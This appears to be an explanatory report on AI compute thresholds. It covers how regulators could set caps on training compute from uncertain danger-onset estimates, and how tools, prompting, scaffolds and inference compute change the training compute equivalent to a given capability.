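# How post-training enhancements and inference compute change the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous

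## Training compute and the point where danger begins

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023 governments have used it to pick out the models that deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Some researchers want to go further and cap training compute, so that nobody builds a model able to help make a biological weapon, or to automate AI research, before anyone knows how to handle it.

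Such a cap requires an estimate of how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. That estimate is hard to make and hard to keep accurate, because developers keep improving a model after its main training run, and users can get more out of it by letting it compute for longer on each task.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, which the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens to the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or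 one order of magnitude (OOM). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen of the newer H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

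Post-training is any training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the compute used in pretraining. But post-training took about 20% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before it answers. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier.

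Inference is the running of a finished model on a task. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, while inference takes about two because it needs only the forward pass. Generating a thousand tokens with Llama 3 405B therefore uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and matching the compute used in the model's pretraining would take about 47 billion answers of that length. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

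Lawyers and researchers disagree about which stages of training to count. The EU counts everything developers do to improve a model before release, including post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually adds so little compute and partly because other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same base model, so constant re-measurement would be a burden. Training compute here means pretraining and post-training together. Even with DeepSeek-R1's 20% for post-training, including it changes the total by only about a tenth of an order of magnitude, much less than the uncertainties discussed below.

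Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. It put the largest run it then knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. When the US order came out, no known model had crossed its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the group projected that around thirty models would have crossed it by the start of 2027.

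### Why regulators count compute

Regulators would like to limit what AI systems can do. Scher and colleagues, who drafted treaty text for limiting AI training, would also prefer this, but nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. Testing after training may be too late. A trained model is a file, about one terabyte for the largest open models, and Barnett points out that a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival.

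A developer can get a fair estimate of training compute before a run starts by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Frontier runs are so expensive that companies plan them closely, and Erben and colleagues judge that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run whether it will cross a given compute threshold.

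Outsiders can also check a developer's reported training compute without seeing the model or its data. They can estimate it once from the model's size and the amount of training text, and again from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Even when the information is honest, the two estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report. Cloud companies' billing records offer a further check. These checks work less well against a developer who forges the paperwork consistently, and they can't detect an undeclared run, which inspectors would have to find by tracking the chips.

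The last and most disputed reason is that compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls smoothly as training compute grows. Lower loss tends to go with more ability, and more ability with more risk. Heim and Koessler describe this as a chain of three imperfect correlations, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Ability can jump even when loss falls smoothly. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. That may be right about the arithmetic, but where the harm is itself all-or-nothing, gradual improvement could still cause a sudden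 rise in risk.

Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should examine more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Advocates of a cap on training compute mostly accept that the proxy is imperfect, but argue that the better measure, testing the model, is available only once the model exists. Later tests can partly correct for a filter set at the wrong level, whereas the first sign that a cap was too high may be a dangerous model. Anyone who proposes a cap should therefore explain how likely it is to be too high.

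### Reading a cap off a distribution

The danger-onset training compute of a capability is the training compute at which a model first has that capability. For GPT-3's arithmetic, a harmless case, it was about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which people learned by training the models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notable dangerous capability.

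The same document explains why the obvious method struggles. A forecaster can use scaling laws to predict the loss of a model larger than any yet trained, but loss means nothing by itself. The forecaster has to connect it to something people care about, for instance by showing that it predicts scores on a benchmark, and the benchmark then has to match the real task, which is notoriously difficult. Each step adds error, so the final estimate is a range that may span several orders of magnitude.

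A danger-onset distribution writes that spread down as probabilities: so much chance that the onset lies below 10²⁴ FLOP, so much that it lies below 10²⁵, and so on. To get a cap from it, a regulator chooses a tolerated probability $p$ and takes the compute below which that much of the distribution lies:

$$P(C^* \le C_{\text{cap}}) = p$$

Here $C^*$ is the unknown onset and $C_{\text{cap}}$ is the cap. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster's median onset for some capability is 10²⁷ FLOP, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. The forecaster then places about two-thirds of the probability between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

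| Tolerated probability that the onset lies below the cap | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 5% | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10²³ |

The cap for a 1% risk is about 3,000 times lower than the forecaster's best guess. It depends on the lower tail of the curve, the part with the least evidence behind it. If the forecaster is less certain and widens the standard deviation to 2 OOM while keeping the same median, the cap for a 10% risk drops from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reasons similarly but gives no probability. It calls its proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is not enough for superintelligence.

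The training compute at which danger begins also differs between capabilities, so each has its own distribution. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological models generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose ones, and the US order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The figures above apply only to general-purpose models, and to one named capability at a time.

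If danger begins at a fixed but unknown amount of training compute, a thousand training runs under the cap are no riskier than one run right at it, because all of them are safe unless the cap is set too high. The tolerated probability therefore applies once to all the runs together, not to each run separately.

### What one number leaves out

That reasoning assumes that a given number of FLOP yields a given capability. Scaling laws hold only while the algorithms and the quality of the data stay fixed, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute itself stresses, and at present both are improving quickly. The onset of a given capability is better written as a function:

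$$C^*(t, I, E)$$

The first argument, $t$, is the year of the algorithms and data, since a developer using later methods needs less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. The same progress can also be measured as the capability gained from a fixed amount of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. The function uses the compute needed for a fixed capability because a cap is set in FLOP.

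$I$ is the inference budget, the compute used to run the model on a task. A model that can sample many answers or reason for longer may do what would otherwise take a larger model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ training FLOP when the model answers in a single pass and perhaps only 10²⁴ when it can use a lot of inference compute. These figures illustrate how large the effect might be and are not measurements. The paper also reviews the existing threshold rules and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference.

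$E$ is the set of enhancements applied after pretraining, such as tools, fine-tuning, or scaffolding (software around the model that organises its steps and memory). Researchers measure the effect of these enhancements by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve performance as much. FLOP spent on fine-tuning still count towards training compute, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

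A regulator should use the largest values of $I$ and $E$ that anyone likely to get hold of the model could achieve with it, including a rival state or a thief. A developer's own tests use whatever tools and budget the developer had, so the onset estimated from them is too high if someone else can do better. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that someone could modify into a harmful one, which seems the right reading for a cap.

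The inference budget and the enhancements can also grow after training has ended. A cap on training compute applies only during the training run, but people can add enhancements and use more inference compute for as long as a copy of the model survives. A model that was safely below the onset in the year it was trained can therefore end up above it with no additional training compute, so the cap has to remain low enough every year. In the invented example, a cap of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP carried a 10% risk. If the whole curve shifted down by one order of magnitude of training compute while the cap stayed the same, the risk would be 27%.

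Barnett gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and models trainable below the threshold must stay harmless. The second condition means that the threshold must lie below $C^*(t, I, E)$ in every year it is in force, for every inference budget and enhancement that someone could obtain. A treaty would most naturally set a single number in FLOP, which does not vary with $t$, $I$ or $E$, so the question is whether one number can stand in for this function.

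## How an improvement is converted into training compute

To estimate the function $C^*(t, I, E)$, a forecaster has to know how many FLOP of extra training would give the same improvement as a given tool, prompt or round of fine-tuning. Papers almost never report this. One reports ten more points on a mathematics exam and another a lower error in predicting text, and these gains can't sensibly be added together or subtracted from a cap on training compute.

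Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the common unit for measuring improvements to finished models. They reviewed published techniques and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of most of them. "Training" in this section means pretraining alone, because they list the compute used by the enhancement itself separately.

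### The definition

The calculation has four steps.

1. Train a model with compute $C$ and measure its performance $p$ without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$ and then given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Report $C'/C$.

If a calculator raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model without a calculator would need five times the training compute to score 55%, the calculator has a gain of 5. The developer should train every model compute-optimally, splitting the compute between model size and amount of training text in whatever way gives the best result. Otherwise the compute used to reach a score will be more than that score requires.

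The third step is the hard one because the model in question usually doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they had to infer $C'$ from scores in other people's papers.

Effective compute is the compute a developer used multiplied by the gains from better software. If a model is pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP and an enhancement is worth a factor of 8, the model's effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the test used to measure the gain, it performs like an unenhanced model pretrained with that much compute, although a compute cap counts only the 10²⁵ FLOP used in pretraining.

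The idea predates the work on post-training enhancements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) put the growth in effective compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 at 7.5 million times. Raw compute had grown 300,000 times, which leaves a factor of 25 for better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, later gave a formula. They start from the usual estimate of training compute, $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, and they treat each year of better algorithms as if it enlarged both the model and its data:

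$$C_{\text{eff}} = 6\,N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}\,D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)} = C\,e^{(\alpha'+\beta')(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the current year, $Y_0$ a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ the rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and of data. Ho and colleagues left out post-training enhancements, so a complete figure would multiply theirs by the compute-equivalent gain, though that product is probably too high. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several improvements to the design and training of small language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the improvements together yielded only 7.9 times.

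Setting a cap on training compute requires estimating how much less compute an enhanced model needs to reach a given level of performance. If an enhanced model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches an ordinary one trained with 10²⁵, the compute required for that level of performance has fallen tenfold. A task that used to need 10²⁷ FLOP won't necessarily need 10²⁶ now, because the gain can change with scale. Ideally, researchers would measure the gain at the level of performance where the danger begins.

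### Beating a larger model

$C'$ is the training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. The simplest way to estimate it, which requires no curve fitting, is to compare a small model that has the enhancement with a larger model that doesn't. If the small model scores higher, $C'$ is greater than the larger model's training compute, so the gain is greater than the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the small model's.

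Davidson and colleagues applied this conversion to verification. Karl Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one this verifier rated highest. With the verifier, a model of between six and seven billion parameters outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that Cobbe's team had only fine-tuned to give correct answers. OpenAI had pretrained both models on 300 billion tokens, so the larger one took about 26 times as much compute to pretrain. Verification therefore improved the smaller model's score by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

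We can't tell from this comparison how far the true figure exceeds 26, because the 175-billion-parameter model was the largest GPT-3 and there was nothing bigger to test against. The compute required has fallen at least 26-fold, so a regulator who enters 26 as the value may set the cap too high and allow a dangerous model to be trained.

Sometimes the figure isn't a lower bound. Google pretrained every size of its PaLM model on the same 780 billion tokens, which was too little text for the largest, with 540 billion parameters. A model with a better balance of parameters and text could have reached the same score with less compute. When a smaller, enhanced model beats PaLM 540B, the ratio of their training compute can therefore overstate the gain, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they overestimated some gains for this reason.

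### Fitting a line

If a paper reports unenhanced scores at two or more scales, a forecaster can draw a curve through them and read $C'$ off it. The usual first guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The gain is then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = R^{\,\Delta_{\text{enh}}/\Delta_{\text{scale}}}$$

where $R$ is the ratio of compute between two unenhanced models, $\Delta_{\text{scale}}$ the difference between their scores, and $\Delta_{\text{enh}}$ the points that the enhancement adds.

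Hunter Lightman and colleagues improved on Cobbe's verifier by having people check every step of each training solution, where the older method had checked only the final answer. This step-by-step verification added about 8 points on a mathematics test. Without it, a model with roughly 200 times more pretraining compute scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model. So 20 points were worth a factor of 200, and 8 points were worth

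$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

On this line, each point corresponds to a factor of 1.3 in training compute. If the true improvement were 6 points rather than 8, it would be equivalent to about 5 times the training compute, and if it were 10 points, about 14 times. This error is tolerable because 8 points is well within the 20-point gap between two existing models, although two models aren't enough to tell whether the relation is a straight line.

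Davidson and colleagues used the same formula for LATS, a scaffold that lets a model explore a tree of possible actions. On a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on that test, and they assumed it used ten times the training compute. The formula therefore treats LATS as equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain, and it extrapolates to a gain more than twice as large as the 15-point difference it is based on.

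### Fitting an S-curve

A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no test score can do. Scores more often follow an S-shape, flat while the models are too weak to answer anything, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. The standard formula for such a curve, the sigmoid, is

$$p = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta \log_{10} C)}}$$

where $y_0$ is the lowest score, $L$ is the distance from there to the highest, $a$ sets the position of the curve and $\beta$ its steepness.

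In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used this method to estimate how large an increase in pretraining compute would match the gain from reasoning training. They fitted a sigmoid to the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built on. On a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's score corresponded to about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o.

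The estimated gain depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the scores. Suppose that a model scores 50% on a test with possible scores from 0 to 100%, that ten times the compute brings it to 70%, and that an enhancement brings it to 90%. With compute on a log scale, a straight line through the first two points makes the enhancement equivalent to 100 times the compute. A sigmoid through the same points makes it equivalent to about 390 times, because each extra point takes more compute near the ceiling. On the sigmoid, going from 50% to 51% takes 11% more compute, while going from 95% to 96% almost doubles the compute needed. Near the ceiling, a few badly worded questions can therefore change the estimate severalfold. A saturated test, on which good models all score near the top, can hardly measure a gain.

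Decent evidence supports an S-shaped relationship between pretraining compute and score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. Sigmoids fitted those top scores about as well as a more flexible curve did, and predicted the next generation of models slightly better. But these results are for post-trained models, and calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires the curve for models without the enhancement. The plain pretrained models in the same study were less orderly, with larger ones often scoring below smaller ones.

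Later GPT baseline models had better algorithms as well as more compute, but fitting a curve to them attributes the whole improvement to compute. This makes compute look more effective than it is and $C'$ too small, so the gain of 9 may be an underestimate, as Ho and Berg point out. Fitting only models of one kind avoids this but leaves few points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that such fits often use three to five models and hold only for that family. Ho and Berg couldn't fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because too few models had both scores and compute estimates.

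### A gain of 1,200,000

The clearest warning about extrapolation comes from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reports scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 1.5%. The extra training raised that to 14.1%, and majority voting, in which the model writes 256 solutions and submits the most common answer, raised it to 25.4%.

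PaLM 540B, trained with 67 times the compute of the smallest PaLM, scored only 8.8%, so the extra training was equivalent to more than a 67-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a line to the PaLM scores. Using this line, they estimated that on MATH the extra training was equivalent to a 1,700-fold increase, and the extra training and voting together to a 1,200,000-fold increase.

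The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. From the smallest PaLM to the largest, the MATH score rose by 7.3 points, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 1.5% to 25.4% takes 23.9 points, which at that rate is six orders of magnitude. The same enhancement looks quite different on tests where PaLM itself improved with size:

| Test | PaLM score, 8B to 540B | Gain from extra training | Gain from extra training and voting |
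|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% to 8.8% | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 1.5% to 7.1% | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 4.1% to 56.5% | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 22.0% to 58.7% | 5 | 12 |

All the large gains are on tests where PaLM still scored near the bottom. If scores on those tests follow an S-curve, the PaLM models sit on its flat lower end, and a straight line fitted to them misses the steep part above. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line fit is the cause. Even so, their summary table lists "> 2000" for training and voting on the two hardest tests, in the notation they use for lower bounds. That number must come from extending the fitted line, because the largest PaLM model had only 67 times the compute of the smallest.

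Taken literally, a gain of 1,200,000 means that an ordinary PaLM would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to score 25% on MATH, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. By the rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues apply to GPT-4, a run of that size would need about 440 trillion tokens of text, more than forty times their estimate for GPT-4. Ho and Berg warn that very large gains can imply a pretraining run that nobody has enough data to carry out. A developer could add text written by other models, but that would probably change how performance grows with compute, so the fitted curve would no longer apply.

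### Relative to which models and which test

Even a careful estimate applies only to the models used as its baseline. Davidson and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, improved PaLM's scores on some mathematics tests as much as about 9 times more training compute would have. When they repeated the estimate with a set of Anthropic models, which they expected to be less undertrained, they got factors between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Part of the difference is that most of these tests were less mathematical. The result on the eighth test, 0.05, was meaningless. It implied that prompting greatly reduced performance, but it came from a fitted line that sloped downward because the 175-billion-parameter model had scored lower than the 52-billion-parameter one.

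The choice of baseline can also create or remove a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The gain from these models grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, an older kind of network, while it stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who extends the first as if it described progress over current models will greatly overestimate future gains.

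The estimated gain also depends on the test. Extra pretraining tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a calculator improves its arithmetic, so a gain of 20 from a calculator doesn't make the model as useful as one with 20 times the training. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had an estimated gain above 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers, but no gain on many ordinary language tests. If a cap is tied to one named capability, a narrow gain matters mainly when it improves that capability. A mathematics score is therefore weak evidence for or against a gain in biological weapons capability.

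Published tests aren't a random sample either. People who invent an enhancement tend to test it where it works, and are more likely to report a comparison with larger models when it favors the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues then kept the highest gain they could find on each test, unless they had a specific reason to reject it. For some tasks $C'$ doesn't exist, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run a laboratory robot however much compute went into training it.

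The gain also excludes the cost of running the enhancement. Verification was worth more than 26 times the training compute, but it made each answer about 200 times more expensive, according to an estimate in the same paper. That is a major expense for a company serving millions of people, but it hardly matters to someone who needs one answer.

### What the number is still good for

Despite these faults, the gain can distinguish a large effect from a small one. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern. Epoch AI, which worked on the survey, puts the typical gain on relevant tests between 5 and 30, or 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of training compute per enhancement. That range is still useful because the uncertainty about where danger begins is so wide. In the invented forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude,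 mistaking a gain of 8 for one of 16 moves the onset by 0.3 orders. Using Minerva's gain of 1,200,000 would move it by about six, from 10²⁷ FLOP to below 10²¹.

It makes sense to rely mainly on gains that fall between the scores of existing models, on tests that resemble the dangerous capability, and to give them as ranges. Estimates extrapolated far beyond the data are better left out, even though a cautious regulator might want to keep them because they support a lower cap. Where only a lower bound is available, the forecaster should allow for a larger gain.

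## Tools, prompting and scaffolding

The cheapest enhancements leave the model's parameters, also called its weights, unchanged or change them slightly in a short round of fine-tuning. A developer can connect a finished model to a calculator or a browser, change the text it receives, or write software that runs it many times on one task. As before, the compute-equivalent gains are measured against pretraining compute alone.

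### How they work

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program to use tools. This program reads the text as it appears. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, asking for a sum or a web search for example, the program pauses the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. A calculator does arithmetic that the model would often get wrong. A browser supplies facts that were missing from the training text, and a debugger shows what a piece of code did when it ran.

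Prompting needs no second program. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few problems with worked solutions, and the model then writes out intermediate steps for the new problem. This helps because each token depends on the text before it, so a model that has written "17 × 4 = 68" can use the 68 in its next step. A model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation while producing a few tokens.

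Many papers call a scaffold a harness. The simplest kind, ReAct, is a loop in which the model chooses an action and the software carries it out and shows the model the result, until the model submits an answer. Many larger scaffolds also keep notes in files or summarise the conversation when it gets long, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Reflexion, a scaffold from 2023, has the model write down how a failed attempt could have gone better and puts that note into the next prompt. Triframe, from the evaluation group METR, uses several copies of the model. Before every action, one copy suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals. The software then carries out the highest-rated one.

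### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain and cost of each technique. Their estimates are for models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era, most of which had little or no training in using tools.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (five tools) | above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
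| WebGPT (browser) | above 13 on long factual questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | above 9 on some tests | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS (tree search) | above 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |

Timo Schick and colleagues fine-tuned Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. It barely improved on translation, even with access to the translator.

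The WebGPT figure of 13 measures the value of more training demonstrations, rather than the value of having a browser at all, which could be higher. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a browser. An eightfold increase in demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from a 13-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter one.

LATS considers five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice for each option, for a total of up to 80 calls. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 prompted with only a few examples. The gain of 10 assumes that GPT-4 took 10 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. A single user needs little compute to run LATS. Eighty answers of a thousand tokens each from Llama 3 405B take about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or three and a half minutes on a single A100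 at peak speed.

### One model, several scaffolds

Developers now train models to call tools and to reason at length before answering. They also build scaffolds for these models, the best known being Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Recent studies therefore tend to compare different scaffolds on the same model, instead of comparing an enhanced model with one without enhancements. They report differences in test scores, not compute-equivalent gains.

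METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in plain ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the resamplings (50.7%), and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

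A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the recent real-world progress came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models, and that METR's own scaffold is almost certainly worse. METR's test is decent evidence against the claim about its scaffold, at least for long tasks that a model does alone. It is weaker evidence on how much the two products contributed to real-world progress, since people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present.

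Liu and Han made a much larger comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real faults in public software projects. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold, which earlier comparisons had mostly not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a plain rerun. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

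No scaffold was best across the seven models. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, where the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

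There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it stopped when a response hit the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. The choice of scaffold had a larger effect on cost, which differed by up to a factor of four for the same model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found the same pattern, with differences of 0 to 8 points in pass rate and up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test built from investment-banking work, also shows a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

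Other comparisons find much bigger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The higher scores came from SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and the lower ones from a generalist scaffold. Gaps like these probably show how bad a scaffold can be, but they don't show that a clever scaffold adds 34 points to a competent one. Liu and Han cite a case in which one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once researchers connected it to the test properly. This matters when testing a model for danger, because a bad scaffold could make a capable model look harmless.

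*ReCreate* (2026) makes a subtler case for large gains. Five scaffolds around the same model solved 184 software issues between them, while the best single scaffold solved 147, so a better design might solve the other 37 too. Some of those 37 are surely luck, because five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more issues between them than the best run did alone. Liu and Han ran two scaffolds twice and found 12 tasks that exactly one scaffold solved in each run. The same scaffold succeeded both times on 5 of those tasks, and a different one succeeded each time on the other 7.

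### Games without instructions

Scaffolds matter far more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come with no rules or stated goal. Players are scored on how many moves they need compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, describes a scaffold that took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The scaffold's designers had worked with a few of the public games, and the foundation thinks such results measure the designers' ingenuity.

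The GPT-5.6 Sol results are harder to dismiss. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with this scaffold. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model scored 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. Neither change added any knowledge of the games, and OpenAI had trained the model to work with its reasoning preserved.

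Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran the same model in Codex with a command line, Python and a folder for its own files. At its highest reasoning setting, the model averaged 89.6% on the 25 public games. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the move limits and the form of the input differed from OpenAI's. But the rise from 13% to 90% is probably too large for those differences to explain.

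Rodionov also tried a scaffold specialised for these games. It sorted the record by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written description of how the game works, and restarted lost games automatically. The general agent could have done all of this by itself.

| Model and reasoning setting | General agent | Specialised scaffold | Difference in points | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
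| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 26 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 21 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8 | 5.3 |

GPT-5.5 in the specialised scaffold and GPT-5.6 Sol in the general agent both scored about 71% at the same setting. Here the scaffold improved the score about as much as a new model release did, though it used about four times as many tokens, weighted by price.

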